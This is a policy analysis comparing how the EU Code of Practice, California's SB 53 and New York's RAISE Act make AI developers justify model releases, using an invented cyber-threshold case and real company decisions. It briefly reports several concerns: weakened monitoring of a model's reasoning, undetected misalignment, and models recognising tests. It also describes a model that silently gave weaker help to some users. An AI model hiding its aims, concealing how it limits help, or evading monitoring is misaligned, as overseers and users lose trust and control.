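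A short framework is easier to adapt when a new kind of model appears, but outsiders can hold a company to its framework only if it contains criteria they can apply. The study's account of SB 53's purpose helps in choosing between flexibility and accountability. If the law exists to generate evidence for later policy, even a flexible framework fails that purpose if it is compatible with every possible test result.

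This suggests asking companies for detail about their decisions before detail about their safeguards. A company can state which kinds of evidence it will consider, how it will treat an inconclusive result, who makes the decision and what would change that person's mind. It can do this without inventing a pass mark for a test that nobody has designed or revealing to attackers how its filters work. In the biology example, a one-sentence commitment to treat an inconclusive trial as a crossed threshold would constrain the company more than ten pages on the design of its classifiers.

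Automated AI research is the hardest case. Singer and colleagues warn that California will have to respond to the possibility of AI systems that fully automate AI research and so accelerate their own improvement. Anthropic's threshold for this is among the most detailed in any framework, but it depends almost entirely on information inside the company. To check it, the state would also need access to the records of progress that the company uses to apply it.

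New York is better placed than California to ask for any of this because its new office can make rules and may consider requiring companies to send it their frameworks and publish more information. The office could use its rulemaking power to define "in detail" for each of the ten subjects, starting with thresholds. California would have to rely on guidance, the attorney general's reading of the statute, or an amendment.

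## Giving reasons for releasing or using a model

A framework sets rules for models in general, and the company has to apply them to a particular model when it decides whether to release or use it. The EU Code requires the company to justify that decision in writing. The two state laws require it to summarize what it tested and what it found.

An invented case shows the difference. A company that has signed the Code wants to release a new model. Under the cyberattack threshold in its framework, if a model can solve 60% of a fixed set of hacking tasks, the company must check the identity of anyone who wants to use the model's advanced cyber abilities. The checks will take two months to build. In testing, the new model solves 104 of 200 tasks, or 52%.

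### From a test score to a decision

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* requires a full assessment before a company puts a model on the market. The company identifies the risks, analyzes each one, and compares the results with its acceptance criteria. If a risk is not acceptable, the company adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

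To identify risks, the company considers five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must also include the four risks that the Code specifies for every model, one of which is cyber offence. It then writes scenarios for each risk, such as an extortion gang using the model to find and exploit flaws in hospital software. The testers must later match the skills of the attackers in these scenarios.

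The analysis combines evidence about the world, such as incident records and forecasts, with tests of the model itself. The company uses both to work out how harm could occur and to estimate its probability and severity. Under the Code, the estimate can be as rough as a one-word score such as "moderate".

The rules on testing are stricter. Testers must get at least as much capability out of the model as the attackers in the scenario could, and must give it the kind of tools it will have in use. They might allow more computing time per task, fine-tune the model, or improve its scaffolding, the software that lets a model run tools and work through long jobs. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares developers' reported practice with this requirement. One method it records is "pass@5", which gives a model five attempts at each task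 and counts the task as solved if any attempt succeeds. A company that allowed only one attempt could report a much lower score for the same model.

The company in the example now has to compare its 52% with the threshold. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 45% to 59%, so even the upper end is just under 60%. But this interval covers only how far the score might have moved with a different sample of similar tasks. It does not cover abilities that the testers failed to bring out. Running 800 tasks instead of 200 would narrow the interval to about 48.5% to 55.5%, but it still would not cover those abilities.

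The Code requires the safety margin to allow for missed abilities, and it mentions the accuracy of similar past assessments as something to consider. Suppose outside users with better scaffolding raised the scores of the company's last two models by 6 and 14 points after release. Adding the average of 10 points brings the new model's score to 62%, which is over the threshold.

Someone has to decide whether 10 points is the right allowance. An allowance of 8 points or more would put the model over the threshold. The product team could argue for 6, because the testers had more time and better tools this time. The security team could argue for 14, because the model will be on sale for a year and users will keep finding new ways to get more out of it. The company could also reasonably add nothing if it chose 60% because it believed that real danger began at 70%, since the threshold would already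 contain a margin and a further allowance would count it twice. Two earlier models are too few to show which allowance is right.

Scoring rules can matter as much as the margin. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (2026) describes how OpenAI handled refusals when testing GPT-6 Astra's capabilities. A model trained to turn down dangerous requests may fail a task because it can't do it or because it refuses. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, which risks overstating the model's abilities but avoids missing them. If 16 of the 96 failures in the example were refusals, the same rule would raise the score from 52% to exactly 60% before any allowance was considered.

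Suppose the company accepts the 10 points and treats the threshold as crossed. It delays the release, builds the identity checks and assesses the model again. Its case for release now depends on the checks, so the Code requires the company to test them as broadly and deeply as that dependence warrants, including against people trying to get round them. In the second assessment, the company finds the remaining risk acceptable and can proceed.

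### What the Model Report must contain

The company must then explain to the AI Office, in its Model Report, why it is proceeding. The report must give a "detailed justification" for why the systemic risks are acceptable, including details of the safety margin. The company must also list the conditions it can reasonably foresee under which this justification would no longer hold. Finally, it must describe how it made the decision, including whether governments or other outsiders had a say, and whether and how independent evaluators' findings informed it.

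Most of the evidence for checking those reasons is in the rest of the Report. The company must include all evaluation results that bear on the systemic risks and describe how it ran and scored the tests. In the example, this would show how the company handled the 16 refusals. It must also supply at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Because the samples are random, the company can't pick only the answers that make the model look harmless. Five samples are too few to estimate a success rate, but they can reveal a broken test, and the AI Office can ask for more.

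The Report also has to compare the model's risk with its safeguards in place to its risk when testers have drawn out everything it can do. If the second risk is much higher, the justification depends mostly on the safeguards, and their failure would be serious. The company must describe each safeguard's limitations as well as its benefits.

The company also has to say how it intends the model to behave, including which principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions and which topics it should refuse. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* notes that this formalizes what developers already do, as in OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The AI Office can use the specification as a standard for judging the model's conduct. If the company's reasons for release depend on the model refusing to write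 attack software, the specification should list that refusal.

The company must include any available reports from independent evaluators in its documentation, subject to confidentiality, and explain why it chose those evaluators. If it used none, it must show that an exception applied. One exception covers a company that searched for qualified evaluators and found none, but that company must treat the lack of evaluators as an additional uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

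Another exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To use this exception, a company must show that the new model scores no higher on relevant light benchmarks, apart from minor increases that add no material risk, and that the company foresees no materially different way for the model to cause harm. This saves the company from rewriting its whole argument for a small variant. However, the second Report then relies heavily on the reasons given for the earlier model, so it will be weak if those reasons were poor.

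The company must revise the Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. For example, a condition that the company listed in advance may have come true, users may have connected the model to new tools, or researchers may have found a better way to test it. For its most capable models, the company normally has to send an update at least every six months, even if none of this happens.

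### Results without an argument in California and New York

California requires much less at release. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report that gives its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. For developers below the $500 million revenue threshold, the report need not include anything else, and none of these items concerns catastrophic risk.

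A large frontier developer must add summaries of its risk assessments, their results, third-party involvement and other steps under the framework. It can put all this in a system card, the longer technical document that companies already publish with a new model.

This duty requires a developer to disclose results but not to argue for its decision. The developer can report a score, a threshold and a safeguard without explaining why together they made release acceptable, what allowance it made for error or what would change its decision. The first summary also covers only assessments done under the developer's own framework, so a developer whose framework requires few assessments has little to summarize.

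The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats the basic list and the four summaries from California's law almost word for word. Two differences bring it slightly closer to the EU's approach. A framework written "in detail" may contain more of the reasoning, and the new office can consider further reporting requirements. The act's examples of such requirements do not include reasons for release, but the list is open-ended. A rule requiring reasons would therefore have some basis in the text, though a developer could object that the legislature copied California's four summaries and deliberately stopped there.

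| Subject | EU Model Report | Transparency report, California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | All results relevant to systemic risk, with methods, scoring and random samples | Summary |
| Why the risk is acceptable | Detailed justification | Not required |
| Safety margin | Details required | Not required |
| When the reasons would stop holding | Foreseeable conditions | Not required |
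| How the company decided | Description, including the influence of outsiders | Only steps taken under the framework |
| Outside evaluators | Available reports, and reasons for choosing the evaluators or using none | Extent of their involvement |

### The same decision in three documents

A large developer selling in all three places would have to describe the cyber decision three times. In the EU Model Report, the core of its reasons might read:

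> The model solved 52% of our 200 cyber tasks (95% interval 45% to 59%). We added 10 points because outside users raised the scores of our last two models by 6 and 14 points. That makes 62%, which is above our 60% threshold, so we are releasing the model only with identity checks on advanced cyber use. Our testers got past these checks in 2 of 1,000 attempts. The chief risk officer approved the release after an outside evaluator reviewed the checks. We will reconsider if more than 1 in 100 attempts to get past the checks succeeds or if the model's score passes 75%.

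A full Report would support each of these statements with pages of evidence, but critics can already challenge the argument. They could ask why the company averaged 6 and 14 instead of using the larger figure, or whether its testers were as persistent as criminals would be.

California's transparency report could be shorter:

> Under our framework, we tested the model on 200 cyber tasks, and it solved 52% of them. An outside evaluator reviewed our safeguards. We require identity checks for advanced cyber use.

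A reader could not tell from these sentences that the company thought the model had crossed its threshold. If the allowance was part of the assessment under the framework, a fair summary of the results should include the 62%. Saying the model had scored "below our threshold" could then be materially misleading. But if the company had never considered an allowance, the statute would not require it to explain why.

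The New York transparency report could use the same three sentences. The difference would be in the framework, where "in detail" might require something like this:

> We raise each model's score on our cyber tasks by the average number of points that outside users added to the scores of our last two models, then compare the result with a threshold of 60%.

The New York reader could add 10 to 52 and ask what the company did about the result. A California framework could arguably replace the second sentence with a promise to take account of uncertainty, which would give the reader no number to add.

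### Reasons that an outsider can check

A detailed justification can still be impossible to test. The AI Office could review the company's paragraph above because it commits the company to specific claims that could each turn out to be wrong.

A company's reasons help most if it fixed its criteria before it saw the score. If the framework already contained the rule about averaging past gains, nobody at the company could choose the 10 points. If a manager proposed the allowance after seeing 52%, an outsider should ask whether the manager would also have proposed it for a model that scored 45%, where it would have made no difference. The Code lets a company confirm its framework shortly before release, so the date when the company added the rule is also relevant evidence.

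The reasons should also include the evidence against release. In the example, this is the 14-point gain, the refusals and any test in which the identity checks failed. The Code requires all relevant results and the limitations of safeguards, which covers most of this evidence. It does not expressly require the company to report that some of its staff opposed the release, although it treats open challenge of risk decisions as a sign of a healthy culture. A company could meet the wording of the Code by putting an awkward result in an appendix and leaving it out of the reasons, so a regulator should want the company to address the worst result in the justification itself.

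The most useful figure in this case is the 8-point allowance at which the decision changes, because readers can use it to see which disagreements matter. Two experts who favor allowances of 9 and 14 points don't need to resolve their dispute, since both would require the identity checks, but experts who favor 6 and 9 do. A confidence interval alone isn't enough to express the uncertainty.

A specific person should also be responsible for the decision. Under the Code, a company must explain how it decided but need not name the person who approved the release, though its framework must describe who is responsible for managing systemic risk. The Code presumes that a company has met its rules on responsibility if, among other things, the executives who run research or products are responsible for the risks their work creates, and a different executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors how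 they manage those risks. Under this arrangement, a board committee oversees both, and an internal audit function checks the system. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies this allocation as the part of the Code's commitment on responsibility that most needs clarification, and provides a detailed checklist for it.

An executive named in the document may want a lawyer to write it, or may refuse any release that could end badly, however large the benefit. But if the document attributes the decision only to "the company", nobody can ask the person who chose 10 points why they chose it. A job title would usually be enough for the AI Office, and would spare the individual some public attention.

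Last, the company should say what would make it reconsider. A promise to look again "if new evidence shows that the risk is unacceptable" adds nothing, because it would apply to any decision. The two conditions in the invented Report contain numbers that an outside tester could check. If either condition is met, the Code requires the company to do a new full assessment and update the Report. If the risk is then no longer acceptable, the company must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. However, the update only has to follow within a "reasonable amount of time", during which an attacker could do a lot of harm.

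Martino Lena doubts that the Code makes companies give enough reasons for their decisions. It requires them to justify their criteria but lets them decide how much to justify and what counts as an adequate justification. Lena's article proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points in a model's life where a company has to make a value judgment, so that every company reports its choices at the same points. The Office would not have to tell companies what to choose.

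The criticism is partly right. Under the Code, OpenAI would have to describe how it scored refusals, which would reveal the choice, but it might not have to explain why it preferred one kind of error to the other. A common list would also help with comparisons. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that biological evaluations are hard to compare across companies because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. But a list can only contain the judgments somebody has already noticed, so a company might answer every item and still leave out the unusual assumption on which its case depends.

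The GovAI report also finds that evaluations of biological risk have focused on ordinary public release and have less consistently covered trusted access programs, which give approved users abilities that others do not get. The identity checks in the example create a trusted access program for hacking abilities. The company's reasons should therefore cover what a verified user could do, including what a thief could do with an honest user's stolen account.

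### Safety cases

Engineers in some hazardous industries give reasons of this kind in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Aviation has long used safety cases. Neither the Code nor the two state laws require a safety case, but a company could submit one as its justification in the Model Report.

A safety case starts with the claim that the writer wants to establish and breaks it down until each part rests on evidence. For the invented model, the top claim might be that releasing it without identity checks would not materially increase the risk of a serious cyberattack. Three smaller claims could support this:

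1. The 200 tasks cover the steps that real attackers find hard.
2. The testers got nearly everything out of the model that attackers could.
3. A model that solves fewer than 60% of the tasks gives attackers little that they don't already have.

The score of 52% is relevant only to whether the third claim applies. Nothing in the test supports the first claim, and the earlier gains of 6 and 14 points are evidence against the second. In a prose justification, a phrase like "based on our comprehensive testing" can obscure such a gap, whereas a safety case makes it easy to see which claim lacks support.

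The argument in the example is that the model is safe because it is unable to do enough harm. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, distinguish this inability argument from three others for advanced AI. A developer might argue that control measures would stop the model from causing a catastrophe, that the model is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or that credible AI advisers judge it to be safe. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) developed a template for the inability argument in cybersecurity. It starts with ways of causing harm, then sets out test tasks that stand in for them, and ends with the test results.

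A company needs different evidence when it changes its kind of argument. At 62%, the invented company can no longer rely on the model's inability, so it turns to its identity checks. Its records of attempts to get past those checks then matter more than its hacking scores. OpenAI's treatment of GPT-6 Astra, as Martino Lena describes it, is closer to an argument from trustworthiness. OpenAI reported that monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. It released the model anyway, treating the model's underlying alignment as the main safeguard, and said it would not accept a further loss of monitorability.

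A safety case for that decision would have to show how OpenAI knew that the alignment was good enough, using evidence that did not depend on the weakened monitoring. Under the Code, reasoning that has become less legible to humans is one of the changes in the risk landscape that a company should report to the AI Office. OpenAI's refusal to accept a further loss could serve as a condition for reopening the decision if the company says how it measures the loss and how much would be too much.

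The structure of a safety case has the writer begin with the conclusion and look for support, which makes it easy to overlook contrary evidence. Some practitioners address this by listing and answering the strongest doubts about each claim, or by having a separate team try to refute the argument.

Written arguments can also make a chain of moderately good claims look stronger than it is. If a company is 90% sure of each of three independent claims, it should be only about 73% sure that all three are true (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). That is far too low for a risk of mass casualties, though each claim might look well supported on its own. In practice, the claims are rarely independent, and nobody has a reliable way to assign such percentages to claims about AI models. The calculation still shows that being confident in each claim may not justify being as confident in the conclusion.

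For now, a full safety case for a frontier model would contain many claims that the science can't support. This is at least as good a reason to write one and mark the gaps as it is to not write one, because the gaps are what a regulator most needs to know about. Some developers would still choose not to write one, and the Code's phrase "detailed justification" is loose enough to allow either approach.

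### Whether the reasons came before the decision

A company can meet every deadline in these laws even if it decides to release a model before writing the justification. California and New York require the transparency report before or at deployment, and the Code requires the company to give the AI Office the Model Report by the time it puts the model on the market. By then the company has probably fixed a launch date, briefed customers and reserved computing power. A team that writes the justification in the final week is unlikely to conclude that the launch should stop.

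Under the Code, a company may proceed only after it has determined that the risks are acceptable, and the Report is supposed to record that determination. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may deliver the full Report up to 15 business days late, but it must send an interim version without delay. The interim version must contain the reasons for proceeding and any material changes in the risk landscape, but most of the evidence can wait for the full Report. This prevents the company from composing its reasons during the three weeks after launch, although the Office may have to read them before it sees the test results.

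The finished text can't show whether the reasons or the decision came first, because a sincere explanation and a rationalization may contain the same numbers in the same order. A dated early draft would show what the company believed before it had the results, and a change of plan would be even better evidence. In the invented case, the company delayed its launch by two months and added identity checks after a calculation that its framework required. That delay is hard to explain unless the calculation affected the decision. If a company's justifications have supported the original launch plan twenty times out of twenty, an outsider has more reason to be suspicious, though a very careful company might produce the same record by fixing problems early.

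The AI Office can look for such evidence under the Code, which requires companies to keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessment and produce the information on request. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. But companies do not have to keep these records in one place and may compile them when the Office asks. A compilation made a year later has the same problem as a justification written in launch week, unless it includes the original messages and drafts.

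Requiring a company to give reasons may do some good even if it writes them after the decision. A manager who knows in March that the AI Office will read an explanation in May may order a better test in April. A late justification also commits the company to factual claims that others can check against what happens next. If the company writes that its identity checks stop 99 attempts in 100 and criminals get through within a week, the AI Office can ask about that specific claim.

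The timing is worst for internal use. The Code's rule about acceptable risk also covers development and internal use, but the Model Report is due only when the model goes on the market. A company's engineers might use a model for six months before the company has to send the AI Office its reasons for allowing it. The state laws require summaries on internal use every three months by default. California lets a large developer choose another reasonable schedule, while in New York the new office has to agree to the change. Neither state requires the developer to explain why it considered the internal use acceptable.

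## How good the published reasons are

The public cannot read the Model Reports that companies send to the AI Office, so outsiders have to judge a company's reasons from its safety framework, the system cards it publishes with new models and, in Anthropic's case, periodic risk reports. Two groups have recently scored such material across the industry, and both gave mostly low marks.

### Marks for frameworks and for companies

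*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve companies' frameworks for SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risk management. Its 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, cover how a company identifies, analyzes and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. The paper includes the supporting quotations and reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so a company can dispute a specific score.

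Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so a typical company could triple its score by adopting practices its peers already use. The gap was widest in governance, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Many frameworks use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no way to measure them, so readers can't judge whether a release stayed within the company's limit.

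Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring is partly subjective and that a company may not do what it has written. They also checked whether a commitment was present without judging its quality, so a company with a clear but reckless risk limit might outscore one with a cautious but vague limit. The criteria follow an earlier proposal whose lead author also worked on the scoring, so a company with a sensible but different approach could lose marks.

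The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than documents. In July 2026, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, including watermarking, military use, and tests of whether models help people do dangerous things. The overall grade is therefore a poor guide to the quality of a company's written reasons. The separate grade for safety frameworks is more relevant.

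| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Summer score (maximum 4.3) | Safety frameworks, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F |
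| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F |

Small differences in these grades mean little. OpenAI's score of 2.28 is 0.02 short of a C+, which would have left its grade unchanged. Each reviewer chose how to weight the indicators, and the Institute publishes only the averages, so a C could mean that all seven reviewers agreed or that they were badly split. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D- for safety frameworks, although the Institute reports that neither has published one. It says their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which measures its opinions more than its safety practices.

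The Index grades frameworks under the same four headings as SaferAI's study. Anthropic came first in both, scoring 34% in one and a B- in the other. Its framework had changed between the two assessments, but the scores probably differ mainly because the standards did. Stelling and colleagues compared companies with industries that have managed lethal risks for decades. The ranking of companies is more informative than any individual score, although the two studies are not fully independent evidence even for the ranking, because they use the same headings.

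### Comparing documents from before and after SB 53

California's law, SB 53, took effect between the two latest editions of the Index. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Patrick Kulp, 2025) reported on the winter edition on 5 December 2025, less than a month before the law took effect. The Institute stopped collecting evidence for the summer edition on 3 June 2026. No dedicated study of how SB 53 has changed company documents seems to have appeared, so these two editions offer the closest available before-and-after comparison.

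Of the eight companies in both editions, one improved its grade, three stayed the same and four fell. Among the five American companies, which SB 53 most plausibly covers, Meta's grade rose, OpenAI's and xAI's fell, and Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's did not change. Among the three Chinese companies, two grades fell and one stayed the same.

These grades don't show that the law improved anything, but they are only weak evidence that it failed. In the summer, the Institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use, either of which could lower a company's grade even if its documents stayed the same. Companies had known the law's text since September 2025 and may have improved their documents before the winter edition. The EU's duties had applied to many of the same companies since August 2025, so even a clear improvement would have had more than one possible cause.

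The Future of Life Institute reported that five companies published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear decision-making authority. Four of the five had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if they approached a danger limit. This suggests that legal deadlines made the documents more complete, while companies kept or widened their freedom to decide.

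A fair comparison would begin with documents from before 29 September 2025, when Newsom signed the law. Raters would score the same part of each document, such as the section on biology, using criteria fixed beforehand. Ideally they would not know the company or the date, though test scores and model names would often reveal both. They would also have to allow for how dangerous the models were. A company can dismiss the risk from a weak model in a sentence but may need pages for one near a threshold, so explanations could get longer because models got stronger.

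At release, SB 53 requires a summary of test results but no explanation of why they were good enough, so the explanations can serve as a control. If the law caused an improvement, the summaries should have improved more than the explanations. If both improved equally, the EU Code, competition or the models themselves would be more likely causes.

Any such study would include very few companies. If five developers were each equally likely to get better or worse, at least four of them would improve 19% of the time by chance (6 of the 32 possible outcomes). Only an improvement by all five, which has a 3% chance, would stand out from chance. Researchers could score several documents from each company, but a company's documents resemble one another, so this would help less than adding companies. New York's requirement for detail takes effect on 1 January 2027 and offers another test. Researchers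 should save the current frameworks now for that comparison.

### Anthropic's biology decision on Claude Mythos 5.2

The scoring studies compare whole companies. A single decision shows more clearly where the evidence stops and the company's judgment begins.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, but organizations must apply for access to Mythos.

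Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 defines the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. On 1 September, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 had reached only CB-1. In November it decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either.

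The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main results from the new system card. Participants used the model in two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths, and graders rated the reports they produced. Several results support Anthropic's conclusion:

- No report, with this model or earlier ones, has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
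- The model cited literature that was only superficially relevant and overestimated how new its ideas were.
- A team of bacteriophage experts wrote the highest-rated report. If the model could replace experts, their own expertise should have mattered less, though one team is thin evidence.

Other results suggest greater danger. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released seven weeks earlier. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within the allotted 16 hours without the model. If a working day is eight hours, then by the graders' estimate people with the model did 15 days of work in at most two, a speedup of at least 7.5 times.

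An outsider could challenge the figures on both sides. The 15 days is an estimate, and the participants gave opinions on how they would have done without the model. A control group without it would be a better test, and the passages Mowshowitz quotes give no figures for one. The teams reported serious operational problems, some of which may have come from the software around the model. If so, the low feasibility scores may partly reflect bad tools, and a better-equipped group might get more from the same model.

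Concluding "not CB-2" from these results requires a judgment that the quoted results do not explain. Mowshowitz agrees with the conclusion but wants to know what higher number would have triggered the threshold. He thinks that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by "vibes", and that it usually decides well. He calls the latest results a modest improvement that is unlikely to have taken the model over the threshold, but he doubts that the method will predict a sudden jump in ability.

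This doubt is more serious because Anthropic compares each model with the one before. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 argues that the model differed "only modestly" from Mythos 5.1 and had not overcome several weaknesses that ruled out CB-2. That argument is reasonable for one release, but if each new model were 10% more capable than the last, the eighth successor would be more than twice as capable as the original (1.1^8 ≈ 2.14). Anthropic could guard against this by publishing a fixed threshold, such as a feasibility score of 5, at which it would treat a model as CB-2 or publish a specific rebuttal.

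### A closer call on automated research

Mowshowitz also disputes Anthropic's conclusion, in the same system card, that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. A model can cross that threshold either by replacing the company's research staff or by helping to double the rate of AI progress. A few days earlier, METR had published an estimate that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and possibly by as much as 3 times.

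If METR's estimate measures the same thing as Anthropic's threshold, an allowance for error of just over 5% would raise the estimate from 1.9 to the threshold of 2. Anthropic could reply that the two measures differ or that the acceleration has not lasted. In September it reported that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling attributable to AI. Either reply would be a legitimate reason, but an outsider would need the internal measures to test it. The decision is hard to defend on METR's central estimate alone, because the estimate's range extends far above the threshold.

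The system card also includes a separate assessment by METR, which shows how an outside finding can be accurate but incomplete. The assessment records METR's observations from 23 September and draws on access to the model and some information from Anthropic (METR, 2026). METR found Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. The second finding addresses whether the model could replace staff, but it does not settle whether progress has doubled, since a company can move twice as fast while its researchers are still essential.

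METR's later report appeared on 5 November, four days before the release. METR refers readers to it for a broader view because it used much more internal information. Anthropic could also review and edit the summary in the card, although METR wrote the first draft and approved the final text. The later report is therefore the better starting point for a reader who wants to contest Anthropic's decision.

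### Google's choice of risks

A company also makes judgments when it decides which risks to test for. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*, published in November 2025, before SB 53 took effect, names four domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information; cybersecurity; machine-learning research; and harmful manipulation. Google says it determined from "early research" that severe risk may be most likely to arise in these domains. It treats misalignment, where a model acts on aims its developers did not intend, under an "exploratory approach".

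A reader can contest this choice without understanding the tests. The EU Code requires companies to assess loss of control for every model with systemic risk, and misalignment is one of the main ways developers could lose control of a model. Google could answer that its machine-learning research domain covers part of the same danger, but it would still have to explain why it uses a less developed method for one of the Code's four compulsory risks than for harmful manipulation. "Early research" is too general a reason for an outsider to assess unless Google identifies which findings led to each choice.

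Google has since revised its framework, and its stated process is close to what the Code asks for. Google DeepMind (2025) says that its assessments include "explicit determinations of risk acceptability", so someone at the company has to decide whether a risk is acceptable, not just report a score. However, the Future of Life Institute found it unclear which body inside Google could halt a release independently of the executives. Readers can more easily trust a determination if they know who made it and whether that person could have refused to accept the risk.

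### Length, completeness and argument

Some of Anthropic's documents from 2026 are long but inconsistent, some are complete but unpersuasive, and some are short but contain a real argument.

The 319-page system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published in June, gave two different ratings for alignment risk, the risk that the model would cause harm by acting on unintended aims. The rating was "low" in the executive summary and "very low" in Section 2.4. Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary to "very low" on 25 June. In its August risk report, Anthropic raised its assessment from very low to low, citing uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Someone who had read only the uncorrected summary would have seen "low" both times and missed the change.

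The same card disclosed that Fable 5 would give less effective help to people building advanced language models, without telling them. Simon Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026) passed on the passage, which another reader, Jonathon Ready, had picked out. Anthropic explained that recent models can speed up their own development and that its terms already banned using Claude to build competitors. These reasons support limiting the help, but not hiding the limit from users. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic made the safeguard visible within 48 hours of a strongly negative reaction. The card's completeness did more good than its argument, because readers who knew about the safeguard could reject the reasons for it.

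By contrast, the executive summary for Opus 5.5 argues against CB-2 in three sentences. It leaves out the test scores but gives clear reasons: the model resembles its predecessor, it still has several disqualifying weaknesses, and these limit its ability to replace scarce experts. A critic could challenge any of these steps, for example by showing that a better prompt removes one of the weaknesses.

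The August risk report is long and carefully structured, but it has a gap that a reader could miss. Anthropic claims that severe misalignment that is both undetected and pervasive is "very unlikely" in its models, and supports this with four weaker claims. It judges such misalignment "unlikely" based on experience with earlier models, "somewhat unlikely" based on each of two arguments about training, and "unlikely" based on its own alignment tests. No single piece of evidence is as strong as the conclusion, so the argument depends on combining them.

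Suppose "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" means 35%, and each figure is the probability someone would reach if they started at even odds and saw only that piece of evidence. If the four pieces are independent, together they lower the probability to about 2%, which most people would call very unlikely. If they all reflect the same underlying evidence, the probability falls only to 20%.

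The true figure would lie somewhere in between, and the evidence probably overlaps a good deal. If a model could hide its aims from this year's tests, earlier models may have hidden theirs too, and both the past experience and the new tests would then be falsely reassuring. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes. The company could show how much its conclusion depends on this by stating how likely it would consider such misalignment if its models recognized most of the tests.

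## Who reads the record and how that shapes what is written

Anthropic published its August risk report on its website, where any skeptic can examine the probabilities. Other records that these laws require go only to a few officials, and companies write differently for officials than for journalists or a future jury.

| Document | Who receives it | What they do not see |
|---|---|---|
| Framework and transparency report (California) | Anyone | Whatever the developer redacts or leaves out |
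| Summary of risk from internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services; New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services | The full assessment |
| Incident report (California) | Office of Emergency Services, which may pass it to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government | Whatever the developer does not yet know or leaves out |
| Annual report on incidents (California) | Legislature and governor | Company names and individual cases |
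| Framework and Model Report (EU Code) | AI Office, with a summary for the public where necessary | Almost nothing withheld from the AI Office; most of the detail withheld from the public |

### Redactions and omissions

A developer in California may redact parts of a published document where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it in the published version, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and must keep the unredacted information for five years.

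Suppose a company blacks out part of its report on a model's hacking abilities. It could explain that it removed the names of 12 tasks because they would show attackers where its filters are weakest. A reader would then know what kind of information is missing and could ask whether 12 names reveal that much. But "removed for security reasons" might also be enough, since the statute sets no standard for the explanation.

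No official has to check a developer's redactions. The developer does not file the unredacted text with the state, so an attorney general who doubts a redaction must first demand to see that text. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that New York's original bill gave the attorney general access to the unredacted safety protocol. The final act instead sends companies' reports to the new office.

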